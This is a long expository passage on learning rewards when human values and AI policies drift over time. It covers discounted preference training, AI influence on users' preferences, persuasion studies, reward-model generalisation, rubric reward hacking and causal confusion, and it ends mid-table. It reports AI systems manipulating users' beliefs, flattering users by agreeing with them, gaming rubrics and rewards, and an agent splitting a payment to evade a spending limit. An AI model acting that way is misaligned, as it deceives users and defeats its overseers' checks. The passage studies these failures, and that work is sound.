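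Suppose a company's labellers had worked from the older text. They might now be wrong to have rejected a reply for its formatting, but would still be right to have rejected dangerous instructions. Because the company has both versions, it can find the labels that depend on the changed passages and ask people to judge those pairs again. This gives it the missing current verdicts on old pairs, and it can keep the other labels. The company has no similar list of changes for users' tastes.

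Relabelling may still require information that nobody saved. The new Spec has a subsection on using conversations, memories and other context to work out what a person wants. If the right style depends on the user, a labeller rereading a January comparison that recorded only a prompt and two replies may have no way to tell which reply fits.

A changed standard also affects comparisons between models. OpenAI notes that newer models' higher scores on its Spec compliance tests were partly to be expected, because the Spec had changed since it trained the older models. An older model can therefore score lower under the new Spec than under the old one, even if its behavior is the same.

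### Giving older labels less weight

Without a list of changes, a developer can assume that recent labels are more reliable and weight them accordingly. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, start from a Bradley-Terry model in which the reward depends on the time *t*:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b \mid x, t) = \sigma\big(r(x,a,t) - r(x,b,t)\big).$$

If *T* is the current period, they estimate today's reward by minimising

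$$-\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,a_i,T) - r(x_i,b_i,T)\big), \qquad 0<\gamma<1,$$

where *a*ᵢ is the reply that someone preferred at time *t*ᵢ. Labels from the latest completed period have a weight of 1, those from the period before have a weight of γ, and so on. The researchers build these weights into direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses no separate reward model, and call the result non-stationary DPO, or NS-DPO. The same weights can be used to fit a reward model.

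At γ = 0.95 the weights sum to about 20, because 1/(1 − γ) is 20. Even a very long history therefore has the total weight of 20 fresh periods. The effective sample size is somewhat larger, about 39 periods, because older labels still help average out noise. But the weighted average age of a label is 20 periods.

The best γ depends on how fast values change. Suppose the company has collected 100 labels a week for several years on whether people prefer chatty replies, and the share who do is near 50% but moving steadily. The last two columns of the table give the typical error in the estimated share, combining noise with the lag from old labels.

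| γ | Total weight | Effective sample | Error if the share moves 5 points a year | Error if it moves 1 point a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5 weeks | 9 weeks | 1.7 points | 1.7 points |
| 0.90 | 10 weeks | 19 weeks | 1.5 points | 1.2 points |
| 0.95 | 20 weeks | 39 weeks | 2.1 points | 0.9 points |
| 0.98 | 50 weeks | 99 weeks | 4.8 points | 1.1 points |

Son and colleagues' theory puts the assumption about speed into a budget. If θₜ* are the parameters of the best policy at time *t*, their total movement must satisfy

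$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \|\theta^*_{t+1} - \theta^*_t\| \;\le\; B_T$$

for a known *B*_T. The change can be gradual or happen in one jump. This plays the same role as 11δ in the example of the chatty reply, and it covers the step to the current period, for which there are no labels.

The theory also requires the reference policy's responses to vary along every feature and every past period to contribute some minimum number of labels. So a method for drifting values still relies on feature-level overlap. If no past response moved money, we cannot learn how people judge payments by changing the weights.

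For policies built on *d* known features, the theory sets γ at 1 − √(*B*_T/(*dT*)). The shortfall in reward then shrinks roughly like √*B*_T / *n*^(1/4) for *n* labels, compared with 1/√*n* when preferences are constant. If *B*_T stays fixed, halving the shortfall takes 16 times as many labels instead of four. Since the theory assumes a roughly constant number of labels per period, *B*_T grows as fast as *n* when values keep changing at a steady pace, so the bound gets worse over time and improves only if the drift slows enough.

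### NS-DPO's experiments

In a small synthetic test, Son and colleagues gradually changed the true preferences during the middle third of 100 periods. NS-DPO was more than 80% accurate on current preferences for any γ from 0.5 to 0.97 and clearly beat ordinary DPO. Training on only the latest third of the data eventually worked about as well but took more steps.

They then trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on three datasets. One used survey answers on global issues, with preferences that moved gradually from those of the United States to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO predicted the final country's preferences with more than 60% accuracy, compared with around 55% for methods that ignore time. Adding the time step to each prompt did not meaningfully help ordinary DPO. The test period was not in the training data, so the model would have had to extrapolate from earlier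 periods.

On UltraFeedback, one reward model supplied the labels up to a certain date and a different one supplied them afterwards. The researchers varied the date of the switch and chose pairs so that the two models disagreed on 50% to 100% of them. When the switch came late and the models disagreed often, NS-DPO could be up to 20 percentage points more accurate. If the switch comes at period 81 of 100, only 20% of the labels reflect the new preferences, but at γ = 0.95 those labels have about 65% of the weight. With fewer than about 14 periods of new labels, the old labels would still outweigh them.

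NS-DPO and ordinary DPO performed about equally well on this dataset when the two reward models disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer. They also performed equally well with no drift, so the weighting did not reduce performance in that case.

The third dataset switched from rewarding helpfulness to rewarding safety. NS-DPO's advantage was larger when the switch was more recent, and it was more than 10 points when the change was gradual. But for the sudden switches, Son and colleagues calculated γ from the date of the switch. A developer would know that date if a standard had been rewritten, but not if users' tastes had changed.

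### Forgetting only what has changed

A single γ discounts every kind of judgement at the same rate. If the company uses weekly periods and a γ of 0.95, a year-old label keeps about 7% of its original weight. That may be right for a label about chattiness, but people probably still want correct invoice totals. Discounting also weakens the protection that pooled labels offer against rare mistakes.

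*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) proposes selective forgetting. Its system chooses one of several responses for a user, receives only the rating of that response, and keeps learning from these ratings. It represents each user and response by a vector *g* of 128 learned features. A matrix *A*⁻¹ records how uncertain the system is about each direction in feature space, and the system gives a bonus to responses it is uncertain about so that it sometimes tries them.

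In the standard method, each rating lowers the uncertainty along the features involved, and it never rises again. PEARL adds some back when a prediction is off by more than that user's recent average error:

$$A^{-1} \leftarrow A^{-1} + \eta\,(r-\hat r)^2\, g g^{\top},$$

where *r* is the actual rating, *r̂* the predicted one, and η a small constant. A user who suddenly gives chatty replies low ratings makes the system uncertain again about features like chattiness. It stays confident about unrelated features, such as accuracy, and the uncertainty can never exceed its initial level.

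They tested PEARL on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated responses from 21 language models. After initial training, they simulated drift by inverting all of some users' ratings, so that each of these users' favourite response became their lowest rated. The table shows the average rating of the chosen responses, on a scale from 0 to 1, after ten passes through the data. "Greedy" always chooses the response with the highest predicted rating but still learns from new ratings.

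| Users with inverted ratings | PEARL | PEARL without added uncertainty | Greedy | No further learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.681 | – | 0.684 | 0.664 |
| 25% | 0.651 | 0.649 | 0.631 | 0.604 |
| 50% | 0.641 | 0.616 | 0.601 | 0.541 |
| 75% | 0.667 | 0.640 | 0.621 | 0.480 |

Random choice scored about 0.54. When half the users' preferences were inverted, continued learning accounted for 6 points of the 10-point gain over the fixed model, and adding uncertainty back accounted for 2.5. When three quarters were inverted, the fixed model did worse than random choice. When no preferences changed, PEARL was not significantly worse than greedy choice.

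Forgetting everything at the same rate did not work well here. The best version using only a window of recent data scored 0.560 with half the users inverted. A version that discounted all the confidence estimates at 0.99 per step scored about six points below PEARL. These results are only indirect evidence against NS-DPO, because it discounts labels in the training loss instead.

PEARL's gains over greedy choice also depended on repeated passes through the data, but real users would not supply the same interactions ten times. After a single pass, PEARL led by a statistically insignificant 0.4 points with half the users inverted and trailed by 1.3 points with a quarter inverted.

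The simulated drift was partial only in that it affected some of the users. It inverted every rating from those users, including any that reflected a wish for accuracy. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy motivate PEARL with people whose preferences about length change but who still want accuracy. These experiments do not test that case.

Neither PEARL nor NS-DPO has been tested on naturally occurring drift. In the NS-DPO tests on UltraFeedback, at least half of the pairs had conflicting old and new labels, and the method began to help only when more than 70% did. In the kidney studies, people departed from their usual answers at most about 20% of the time, and much of that was probably noise. Those studies lasted days, so they do not rule out large changes over a year, but they give no reason to expect 70% of judgements to reverse. It is also unknown whether people's judgements of an assistant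 change gradually or suddenly, and whether their views on style change faster than their views on accuracy. A developer could choose the γ that gives the best predictions of the most recent labels, but that value would fit only the pace of past changes.

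## Values changed by the AI system itself

The assistant may cause some of the change in its users' values. Someone who uses a chatty assistant every day for months may come to expect small talk, or may grow sick of it. Either way, the policy being scored has changed the people whose judgement defines the right score. A change in taste caused by fashion, by contrast, would have happened whichever policy the company had trained.

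### Judgements that depend on the assistant

Writing the potential outcome as *L*(*x*; *y*, *y*′) assumes that a person has one answer for each pair of replies. If using an assistant changes people's answers, the notation needs another entry, *L*(*x*; *y*, *y*′; π), where π is the assistant the person has been using. Labels collected before launch show how people judge a pair when they have never used the assistant, but in December the company wants to know how people judge it after months of use. No label from before launch could have come from such a person, so overlap fails structurally.

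New labels from December's users fill the gap, but they record values that the assistant helped to form. Suppose 60% of people prefer chatty replies after months with a chatty assistant, and 60% prefer terse replies after months with a terse one. A company that ships either assistant and then collects new labels will find that most users prefer the style it shipped. It will conclude that it chose well, and further rounds of labelling will never reveal a mistake. Both policies are stable in the sense used for repeated retraining, so stability cannot show which is better.

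A randomised experiment could measure the assistant's influence on users' judgements. The company would give new users a chatty assistant, a terse one or none for three months, then ask everyone to judge the same pairs. Any drift in the group without an assistant would come from outside causes. But as more people use assistants, it gets harder to find anyone for that group, and eventually the company may have no labels from people who have never used one. Even if the experiment worked perfectly, the company would still have no rule for choosing between the three groups' judgements, all of them accurate.

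### A reward function for each state of mind

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this choice explicitly. At step *t*, the world is in state *s*ₜ and the person is in a cognitive state θₜ, which includes anything that affects their evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's action *a*ₜ can change both:

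$$(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}) \sim \mathcal{T}(\,\cdot \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t).$$

Each cognitive state has its own reward function, *R*_θ, so the same action can have several scores. To train an AI over *H* steps, developers have to decide which scores to add up. Four of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare are:

| Objective | Whose values count | Quantity to maximise |
|---|---|---|
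| Initial reward | The person at the start | Σ *R*_θ₀(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁) |
| Real-time (current) reward | The person at the time of each action | Σ *R*_θₜ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁) |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Σ *R*_θ_H(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁) |
| Privileged reward | The person in one chosen state, θ* | Σ *R*_θ*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁) |

Under one definition, an AI influences a person if that person's values develop differently than they would have if the AI had done nothing. An objective rewards influence if every optimal policy for it influences the person.

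In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. He scores the two actions as follows:

| Bob's state | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

If Bob starts in his natural state and the AI acts three times, the totals are:

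| Objective | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | 30 | −300 |
| Real-time reward | 30 | 100 |
| Final reward | 30 | 300 |
| Privileged reward, natural Bob | 30 | −300 |
| Privileged reward, influenced Bob | −300 | 300 |

Mixing the two actions never scores higher than the better of these two policies. Maximising initial reward therefore means leaving Bob alone, while maximising real-time or final reward means influencing him. Under real-time reward, Bob gives the first conspiracy theory −100 points and each later one 100. Over *H* steps this totals 100(*H* − 2), compared with 10*H* for doing nothing, so influence scores higher from three steps onwards. Under final reward, influence scores higher even with a single step, because Bob judges the action after it has changed him.

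Shortening the horizon removes some incentives for influence and creates others. A recommender that looks only one step ahead may show clickbait, which gets a click now but makes the user trust its recommendations less. A recommender with a longer horizon would account for that loss of trust.

Initial reward also has problems. If Bob had already been a conspiracy theorist when the developers learned his values, the optimal policy would keep showing him conspiracy theories and would draw him back if he lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Maximising initial reward can even push people away from their initial values. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. An AI that maximises his initial reward makes him a poet, after which he gives every further step a reward of −10.

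Actual training methods only roughly match these objectives. Carroll and colleagues compare recommender systems trained on clicks to real-time reward. They compare standard RLHF for chat to final reward, because labellers judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them. Training an AI for long conversations with a fixed reward model, like the office assistant's January model, is closer to initial reward. Retraining that model in December would bring in newer values but would not necessarily undo lock-in, because an influenced Bob would ask for more conspiracy theories.

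Changing users' preferences can also help an AI satisfy a whole group. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024), in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, point out that less diverse preferences may be easier to satisfy. If 60% of users want chatty replies and 40% want terse ones, an assistant with a single style can please at most 60%. If it persuades three quarters of the minority to prefer chatty replies, it can please 90%.

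### How far AI systems move people's views

These examples show what an objective would reward, but not whether real systems can change people this much. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the same ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

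Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. If the share of people choosing one reply over another shifted by the same amounts from an even split, the reward lead would change by 0.04 for the 1-point shift and 0.90 for the 21-point shift. A change of 0.90 is slightly more than the chatty reply's entire lead in January.

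The covert chatbot could argue for its position only when a conversation reached the right topic, which may explain part of the difference. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because chatbots cannot force users into openly persuasive conversations. Tadepalli (2026) similarly argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the strong effects found in studies have not carried over to the real world.

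Large effects can also fade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems changed people's views on policy more than champion debaters did. But when 2,782 participants rated their views again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the 21-point shift shrank by the same proportion, about 3 points would remain. Daily use of an assistant could keep renewing such an effect, which a follow-up to a single session cannot measure.

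An opinion about economic policy also differs from a standard for judging replies. Someone persuaded to support a tax may give a higher rating to a reply that defends it, but has no obvious reason to change their mind about how long replies should be or when an agent should ask permission. The 21-point result therefore does not show that one conversation can change those standards, and the 1-point result does not rule out gradual influence on them. People see an assistant's chatty style in every reply, but see its arguments about a tax only when the subject comes up, and they can get used to a style without hearing any argument for it.

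Evidence on how people judge AI itself is more relevant. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) followed people for a month as they used AI that sought or avoided a personal relationship. On average, participants found the relationship-seeking AI more engaging and likeable, but its appeal declined as they kept using it. The paper concludes that short-term preferences, like those typically used in training, overestimate how much people will approve of this behaviour in the long term. New labels would help here because they would show that people had tired of behaviour that the early labels rewarded.

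Using AI can also make people want to use it more. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that people who shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. In the laboratory experiments they made this choice straight after the conversation, so the effect may have been brief. In another experiment, people discussed personal situations every other day for three weeks with an AI that was sycophantic (it flattered and agreed with them), neutral or challenging, while a fourth group used no AI. The main finding is the paper's title, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), so in this case the AI changed the standard people apply to each other.

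Ratings can change without values changing. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. Those who heard the case for it rated the AI as more informative and collaborative, and trusted AI more. Used as labels, these ratings would have favoured the misleading conversations. But the participants may have valued accurate information as much as before and failed to recognise it. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot.

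The remedy depends on whether a person's beliefs or preferences have changed. Correcting the facts can fix a rating that rests on a false belief, and in Costello and colleagues' study, later corrections did reverse the increase in conspiracy belief. Corrections would not help if someone understood the facts and now wanted something different. In Carroll and colleagues' model, a person's cognitive state includes both beliefs and preferences, so a change in either is treated as a new reward function.

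### Which changes should count

Suppose that the share of the office assistant's users who prefer itemised payment reports to one-line confirmations rises from 40% in January to 60% in December. The users may have learned from the assistant that itemised reports reveal mistakes, or the assistant may have exaggerated the risk of mistakes so that people would spend longer reading its reports. The preference labels are the same in both cases, so collecting more of them would not show which happened.

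Many people would accept the first kind of influence and reject the second. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) similarly distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that influence on preferences is "neither bad nor avoidable". Teachers and doctors change what people want, often for the better, and any design makes some choices easier than others. Kanwal and Tran therefore propose limits on influence instead of a ban. An AI should not set people's short-term wants against their deeper values, or increase the factual errors behind their preferences. People should still endorse what happened when they look back on it. When the AI is unsure what someone wants, it should keep that person's options open.

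They also limit how far and how fast an AI may move people's preferences. If π is the AI's policy, π₀ a baseline policy and *d* a measure of distance, then

$$d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big) \le \delta_{\max} \ \text{ for every } t, \qquad \sum_t d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big) \le B.$$

The baseline might be an AI that intervenes as little as possible or, in education, a human tutor.

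No single limit is enough. Bob's change would pass the test of looking back, because as a conspiracy theorist he approves of how he became one. The rule about factual errors would protect him if the theories were false. A speed limit might also protect him, but it could stop someone from rightly changing their mind in an afternoon. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their constraints rest on normative choices and that the goal is underdetermined until someone decides which changes count as improvements. They also warn that a baseline of no intervention is a poor guide when existing preferences come from something like addiction. Their proposal is theoretical, and they have not tested it on people.

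Carroll and colleagues give a reason to doubt that data on people's preferences could settle the matter. They describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise or do nothing. While she is tired, she assigns a reward of −100 to being nudged and 10 to being left alone. Once she has exercised, she assigns 100 to being nudged and −100 to being left alone. Bob's rewards are the same. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but no rule based only on the rewards and how they change can yield both choices.

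The model leaves out relevant facts, such as that exercise is healthy and the conspiracy theories are false, and a rule that used those facts could treat the two cases differently. Carroll and colleagues accept that the description is incomplete but doubt that developers could collect everything relevant in practice. Someone would also have to decide that health and truth should outweigh what Diana and Bob want now. Treating people's values as part of each case does not avoid the decision, because scoring every action by the person's current values is the same as using the real-time objective.

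Carroll and colleagues also propose a cautious objective that avoids choosing between a person's possible selves. It allows a policy only if every one of those selves would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. Natural Bob and tired Diana both object to being influenced, so doing nothing is the only policy the objective allows in either example.

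## Does missing overlap make a learned reward unreliable?

The office agent's reward model returns a score for everything the agent does in December, whether or not the January labels cover it. The argument against trusting those scores has four steps:

1. Where overlap is missing, the labels alone do not determine the reward.
2. Real training pipelines often reach such cases.
3. The reward model's architecture, its pretraining and the features it relies on fill the gap, and these are not dependably right.
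4. A high score in such a case is therefore weak evidence that people would approve.

The main reply is that overlap is sufficient for a reliable reward but not necessary, because the features that new cases share with labelled ones may be enough. The strength of the argument depends on how often those shared features are enough.

### What 200 nats can mean

In the first round of the simulation by Wolf and colleagues, the average gold score turned negative only beyond about 200 nats, well past the point where exact overlap ended. Shared features probably explain much of this gap.

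Distance in nats is also a poor measure of unfamiliarity. Suppose an ordinary January reply has 200 tokens, and the January model gave each one a 30% chance. A policy that always writes this reply is 241 nats from the January model, yet any labeller could judge the reply, and the labelled data includes many like it. A policy that writes nonsense could be the same distance away.

A policy can also remain fairly good after the reward model has stopped improving it, so the positive average doesn't show that the scores at 150 nats were accurate.

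### How a score carries over to new wording

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, work out how training on one pair changes the score of another reply. An ordinary reward model turns each prompt and response into a long list of numbers, *h*, called a hidden representation, and computes the score as a weighted sum of them. If only the weights change during training, one small update on a labelled pair changes the score of a new case *c* by about

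$$\Delta r(c) \approx \eta\, g\, \big\langle h(c),\; h(\text{chosen}) - h(\text{rejected}) \big\rangle,$$

where η is the learning rate and *g* is a positive number that is larger when the model ranked the pair wrongly. The score rises if the new case resembles the chosen reply more than the rejected one.

Suppose *h* has only two entries, one for clarity and one for moving money. A January pair contrasts a clear reply, (1, 0), with an unclear one, (0, 0). The update raises the score of every clear reply, including a clearly explained payment, (1, 1), which no labeller could have seen. The second entry is 0 in every January reply, so training never changes its weight. A clearly explained payment to the wrong account gets the same score as one to the right account, because both are (1, 1).

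Real representations have thousands of entries and come from a language model trained on many texts about invoices, fraud and apologies. The representation of a payment to the wrong account may therefore resemble those of factual mistakes that labellers rejected. This similarity is the best reason to expect a reward model to work beyond its labels, and it comes from pretraining rather than the labels.

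Razin and colleagues show that how well a reward model handles unfamiliar wording can depend heavily on its design. They compared ordinary reward models with implicit ones, which score a reply by how much training has raised its probability under the language model. Both kinds started from the same language models and used the same labels and loss. The chosen responses were four ways of agreeing with a statement, and the rejected ones were four ways of disagreeing. Both kinds ranked these responses perfectly, even for new statements. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the ordinary reward models still got 100% right and the implicit ones got about 2%.

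Both had fitted the labels perfectly, so label fit does not explain the difference. The implicit models' 2% accuracy is far worse than guessing, so they had learned to prefer the wrong paraphrases. In a larger test on UltraFeedback, ordinary reward models usually did better than implicit ones on paraphrased and translated replies, although they lost some accuracy too. But on mathematics and code, the implicit models did as well or better.

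### Judges outside their training domains

Training a generative reward model, which reasons before giving a verdict, in other domains added little to its judgement of chat in one study. *RM-OPD* (2026) trained the model by combining specialists from three domains, then tested it on chat and writing. It was right on 61.0% of ordinary chat comparisons, up from 59.4% before this training. On tests that ask for the best of several replies, it scored 52.3% for creative writing and 52.7% for professional content. Guessing would score below 50% on those tests, so the model had some ability.

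Letting a reward model look things up can help. *OpenReward* (2025) describes a reward model that uses tools to gather evidence about long answers. Trained on 27,000 examples, it clearly beat other reasoning reward models on benchmarks unlike its training data. Retrieved evidence can show whether a claim in an unfamiliar answer is true, which no collection of old preferences could do. It helps less with predicting what people want, such as whether they would want the agent to pay an invoice early.

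### Written principles

Another approach is to write down what people want in a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. A second language model, the verifier, decides which criteria a response meets, and the reward is usually the weighted share of criteria met. A criterion such as "Does not pay the same invoice twice" applies from the agent's first payment, even if no one has labeled any payments.

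People can therefore set a rubric's weights without overlap, but they have to think of everything that matters when they write it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when rubric writers miss something. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. A panel of three leading models checked the verifier's verdicts.

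With a weak verifier, many of the gains were false. In medicine, the share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger verifier, the share stayed between 15% and 21%, but the answers still got worse in ways the rubrics did not cover. Judges who used the medical rubrics preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubrics, the same judges preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%.

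The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and under 9% rewarded avoiding something. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this imbalance caused the decline in the other qualities, though they did not test this by changing the rubrics. All their judges were language models, and they ran each configuration once. Still, these rubrics were written for the questions the model was answering, so a rubric written for chat would presumably omit more of what matters about payments.

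Adding up points across criteria also lets a response miss a critical criterion and recover the reward from easier ones, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out. Suppose the office agent's rubric gives 3 points for paying the right supplier and 1 point for each of four details in its report. An agent that pays the wrong supplier but includes all four details gets 4 points out of 7, the same as an agent that pays the right supplier and includes only one. Grouping criteria that must all hold would fix this, if someone knows which criteria those are.

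### Programmatic checks

A program can sometimes replace the learned reward. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, trained agents to plan trips using six search tools. A separate model converted each finished plan into a standard format, and fixed rules then checked, for example, that the plan stayed within budget and contained no invented facts. The training used no KL penalty. A 7-billion-parameter model met every constraint 19.7% of the time after imitation training and 62.8% of the time after reinforcement learning.

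Such a rule needs no overlap, because it scores new plans correctly for the same reason it scores old ones correctly. *RoboScape-R* (2025) tested a robot that had learned to put a green pepper on a plate by having it do the same with garlic. A rule that read the simulator's physical state still worked, but a learned reward that had not seen the new scene gave meaningless scores. A second learned reward, built on a model that predicts how scenes develop, also worked, so learning from data was not itself the problem. Only the policy trained with this second reward managed the new task.

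The office agent's company could check that each payment matches an invoice, goes to an approved supplier and stays below €5,000. These checks would be as reliable in December as in January. But they would not show whether the manager wanted to withhold payment during a dispute, whether the agent should have asked first or whether its explanation was misleading. They would show whether the goods had arrived only if someone had recorded it. An agent might also split a €12,000 payment into three to stay under the limit. Developers use learned rewards mainly for the judgements that such checks leave out.

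### Why a low average error is not enough

A reward model with a low average error can still mislead the policy, as in the example of the odd birthday message. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *Chasing the Tail* that errors among the best replies cause most of the harm. They assume that the true quality of the starting policy's replies to a prompt is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The reward model assigns the same range of scores, but not always to the right replies.

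Take two flawed reward models. One ranks the worse half of replies correctly and reverses the order of the better half, and the other does the opposite. Both get 75% of random pairs right, since they fail only when both replies come from the reversed half. With a KL penalty weight of 0.1, Zhang and colleagues' formula gives these results:

| Reward model | Accuracy on random pairs | Average quality after optimisation |
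|---|---|---|
| Correct everywhere | 100% | 0.90 |
| Worse half reversed | 75% | 0.90 |
| Better half reversed | 75% | 0.60 |

The policy starts with an average quality of 0.50 and moves only 1.3 nats in each case. An accuracy test could not distinguish the two flawed reward models.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, prove a bound that brings overlap back in. Let *r* be the learned reward, *r** the true one and *p* the distribution of labelled replies. Let *J* be a policy's average true reward minus its KL penalty, with penalty weight β. Then

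$$J(\pi_{r^*}) - J(\pi_r) \;\le\; \frac{C}{2\beta}\,\mathrm{Var}_p(r^* - r),$$

where *C* is the largest density ratio, relative to *p*, of any policy trained on *r*, on *r** or on a blend of the two. The variance measures the error on labelled kinds of replies, and *C* measures how much optimisation can magnify it.

Suppose one in 1,000 January replies is odd, with a true reward of −1, but the reward model scores it 1. Every other reply has a true reward of 0 and the right score. The average squared error is only 0.004. With β at 0.1, optimisation multiplies the odds of an odd reply by *e*²·⁵ four times, or *e*¹⁰ in total, so odd replies make up 96% of the new policy's output. *C* is then 957, and the bound is 19. The actual shortfall is 1.6, so the bound is loose, but it reflects a real danger that the average error doesn't show. For payments, *C* is infinite, so there is no bound.

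Selecting the best of several replies has a similar effect. According to *Privacy Without Regret* (2026), the worst-case loss from picking the top-scoring of *n* replies grows like √*n*, even if the average error stays fixed. Yet by the reward model's own scores, the chosen replies appear to improve steadily as *n* grows, because the top-scoring reply beats a random one with probability *n*/(*n* + 1).

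Dandapanthula and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. A language model answered trivia questions after the user had suggested a wrong answer, and it had to choose between that answer and the correct one. At first it was wrong 3.1% of the time. The researchers then optimised it against a judge that they had instructed to reward agreement with the user, and errors rose to 37.7%. Labelling 256 of the original model's answers still left errors above 33%, because 97% of those answers were correct and did not expose the judge's mistake.

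To choose better replies to label, they work out which policy would result from optimising against the current judge, then sample from it with extra weight on its rarer replies. With 256 labels chosen this way, errors fell to 2.1%. In a second experiment, on writing clinical notes, a judge rewarded notes that recorded vital signs, including invented ones. After they corrected the judge with eight of the original model's notes, 19.8% of the final notes had three or more invented vital signs. With eight notes chosen by the new method, the figure was 1.0%. A language model, not a physician, supplied the labels. The method can find mistakes before a full training run exploits them, but it samples only what the model could already write, so it would never have produced a payment in January.

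Some errors are harmless. If the reward model scores payments far too low, the agent will avoid making them, which is useless but safe. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) sorts errors by their effect on training and shows that size is not the most important factor. A bad reply can attract the policy if it scores above the best one, and even a middling score can slow training by holding the policy near that reply for a while.

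Selection also makes a high score weaker evidence that an action is good. Suppose half of the agent's possible payments are good, and 80% of the good ones get a high score, compared with 20% of the bad ones. A payment with a high score then has an 80% chance of being good. If training teaches the agent to make its payments look right, 99% of the good ones and 95% of the bad ones might score highly. With half of the payments still good, one with a high score would have only a 51% chance of being good.

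### Causal confusion

Researchers saw the same pattern in small robotics tasks before it became widely known through chatbots. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated tasks. They generated the labels from a known reward, so they could compare policies trained on the learned reward with policies trained on the true one.

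| Task | Test accuracy of learned reward | Success, trained on learned reward | Success, trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards scored the failing policies above the successful ones, so the reinforcement learning algorithm did not cause the failures. In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded movements approached the patient's mouth from the front. Moving the spoon further back was almost always an improvement, so the reward model learned that further back was better. The robot trained on this reward moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. The test comparisons had the same gap as the training comparisons, so accuracy on them did not reveal the problem.

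If two features always occur together, more comparisons cannot show which one people prefer, but other information can. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that should pick up a large box. If every large box in the comparisons is red and every small one is blue, the labels fit a preference for red just as well. The paper's method adds a short reason to each comparison, such as "it picks up the large box", and trains the reward model to base its predictions mainly on features that match the reason. When features that had occurred together no longer did, the model's accuracy was up to 1.5 times that of the other methods tested.

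A labeller in January might have explained a choice between two chat replies by writing "because it asked before deleting my files". That reason is more useful for judging a payment in December than the choice alone. The reward model would still have to generalise the need for caution from deleting files to spending money, much as Claude's training on ethical advice in chats carried over to its conduct as an agent.

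### Pooling old labels or discounting them

Policy drift and value drift can both break overlap, but policy drift is a reason to pool old labels, while value drift is a reason to discount them, as NS-DPO does.

Suppose the company labels 10,000 comparisons a month from January to December. In February the policy overuses repetitive birthday messages, so 5,000 of that month's comparisons include one, and labellers reject them. No other month's comparisons include these messages. The share of people who prefer a chatty reply falls steadily from 70% in January to 40% in December. The table shows what happens if each label keeps a fixed fraction of its weight from one month to the next.

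| Weight kept each month | Estimated share who prefer chatty replies (now 40%) | Weighted number of labels on repetition |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (pooling) | 55% | 5,000 |
| 90% | 52% | 1,743 |
| 80% | 48% | 537 |
| 50% | 43% | 5 |

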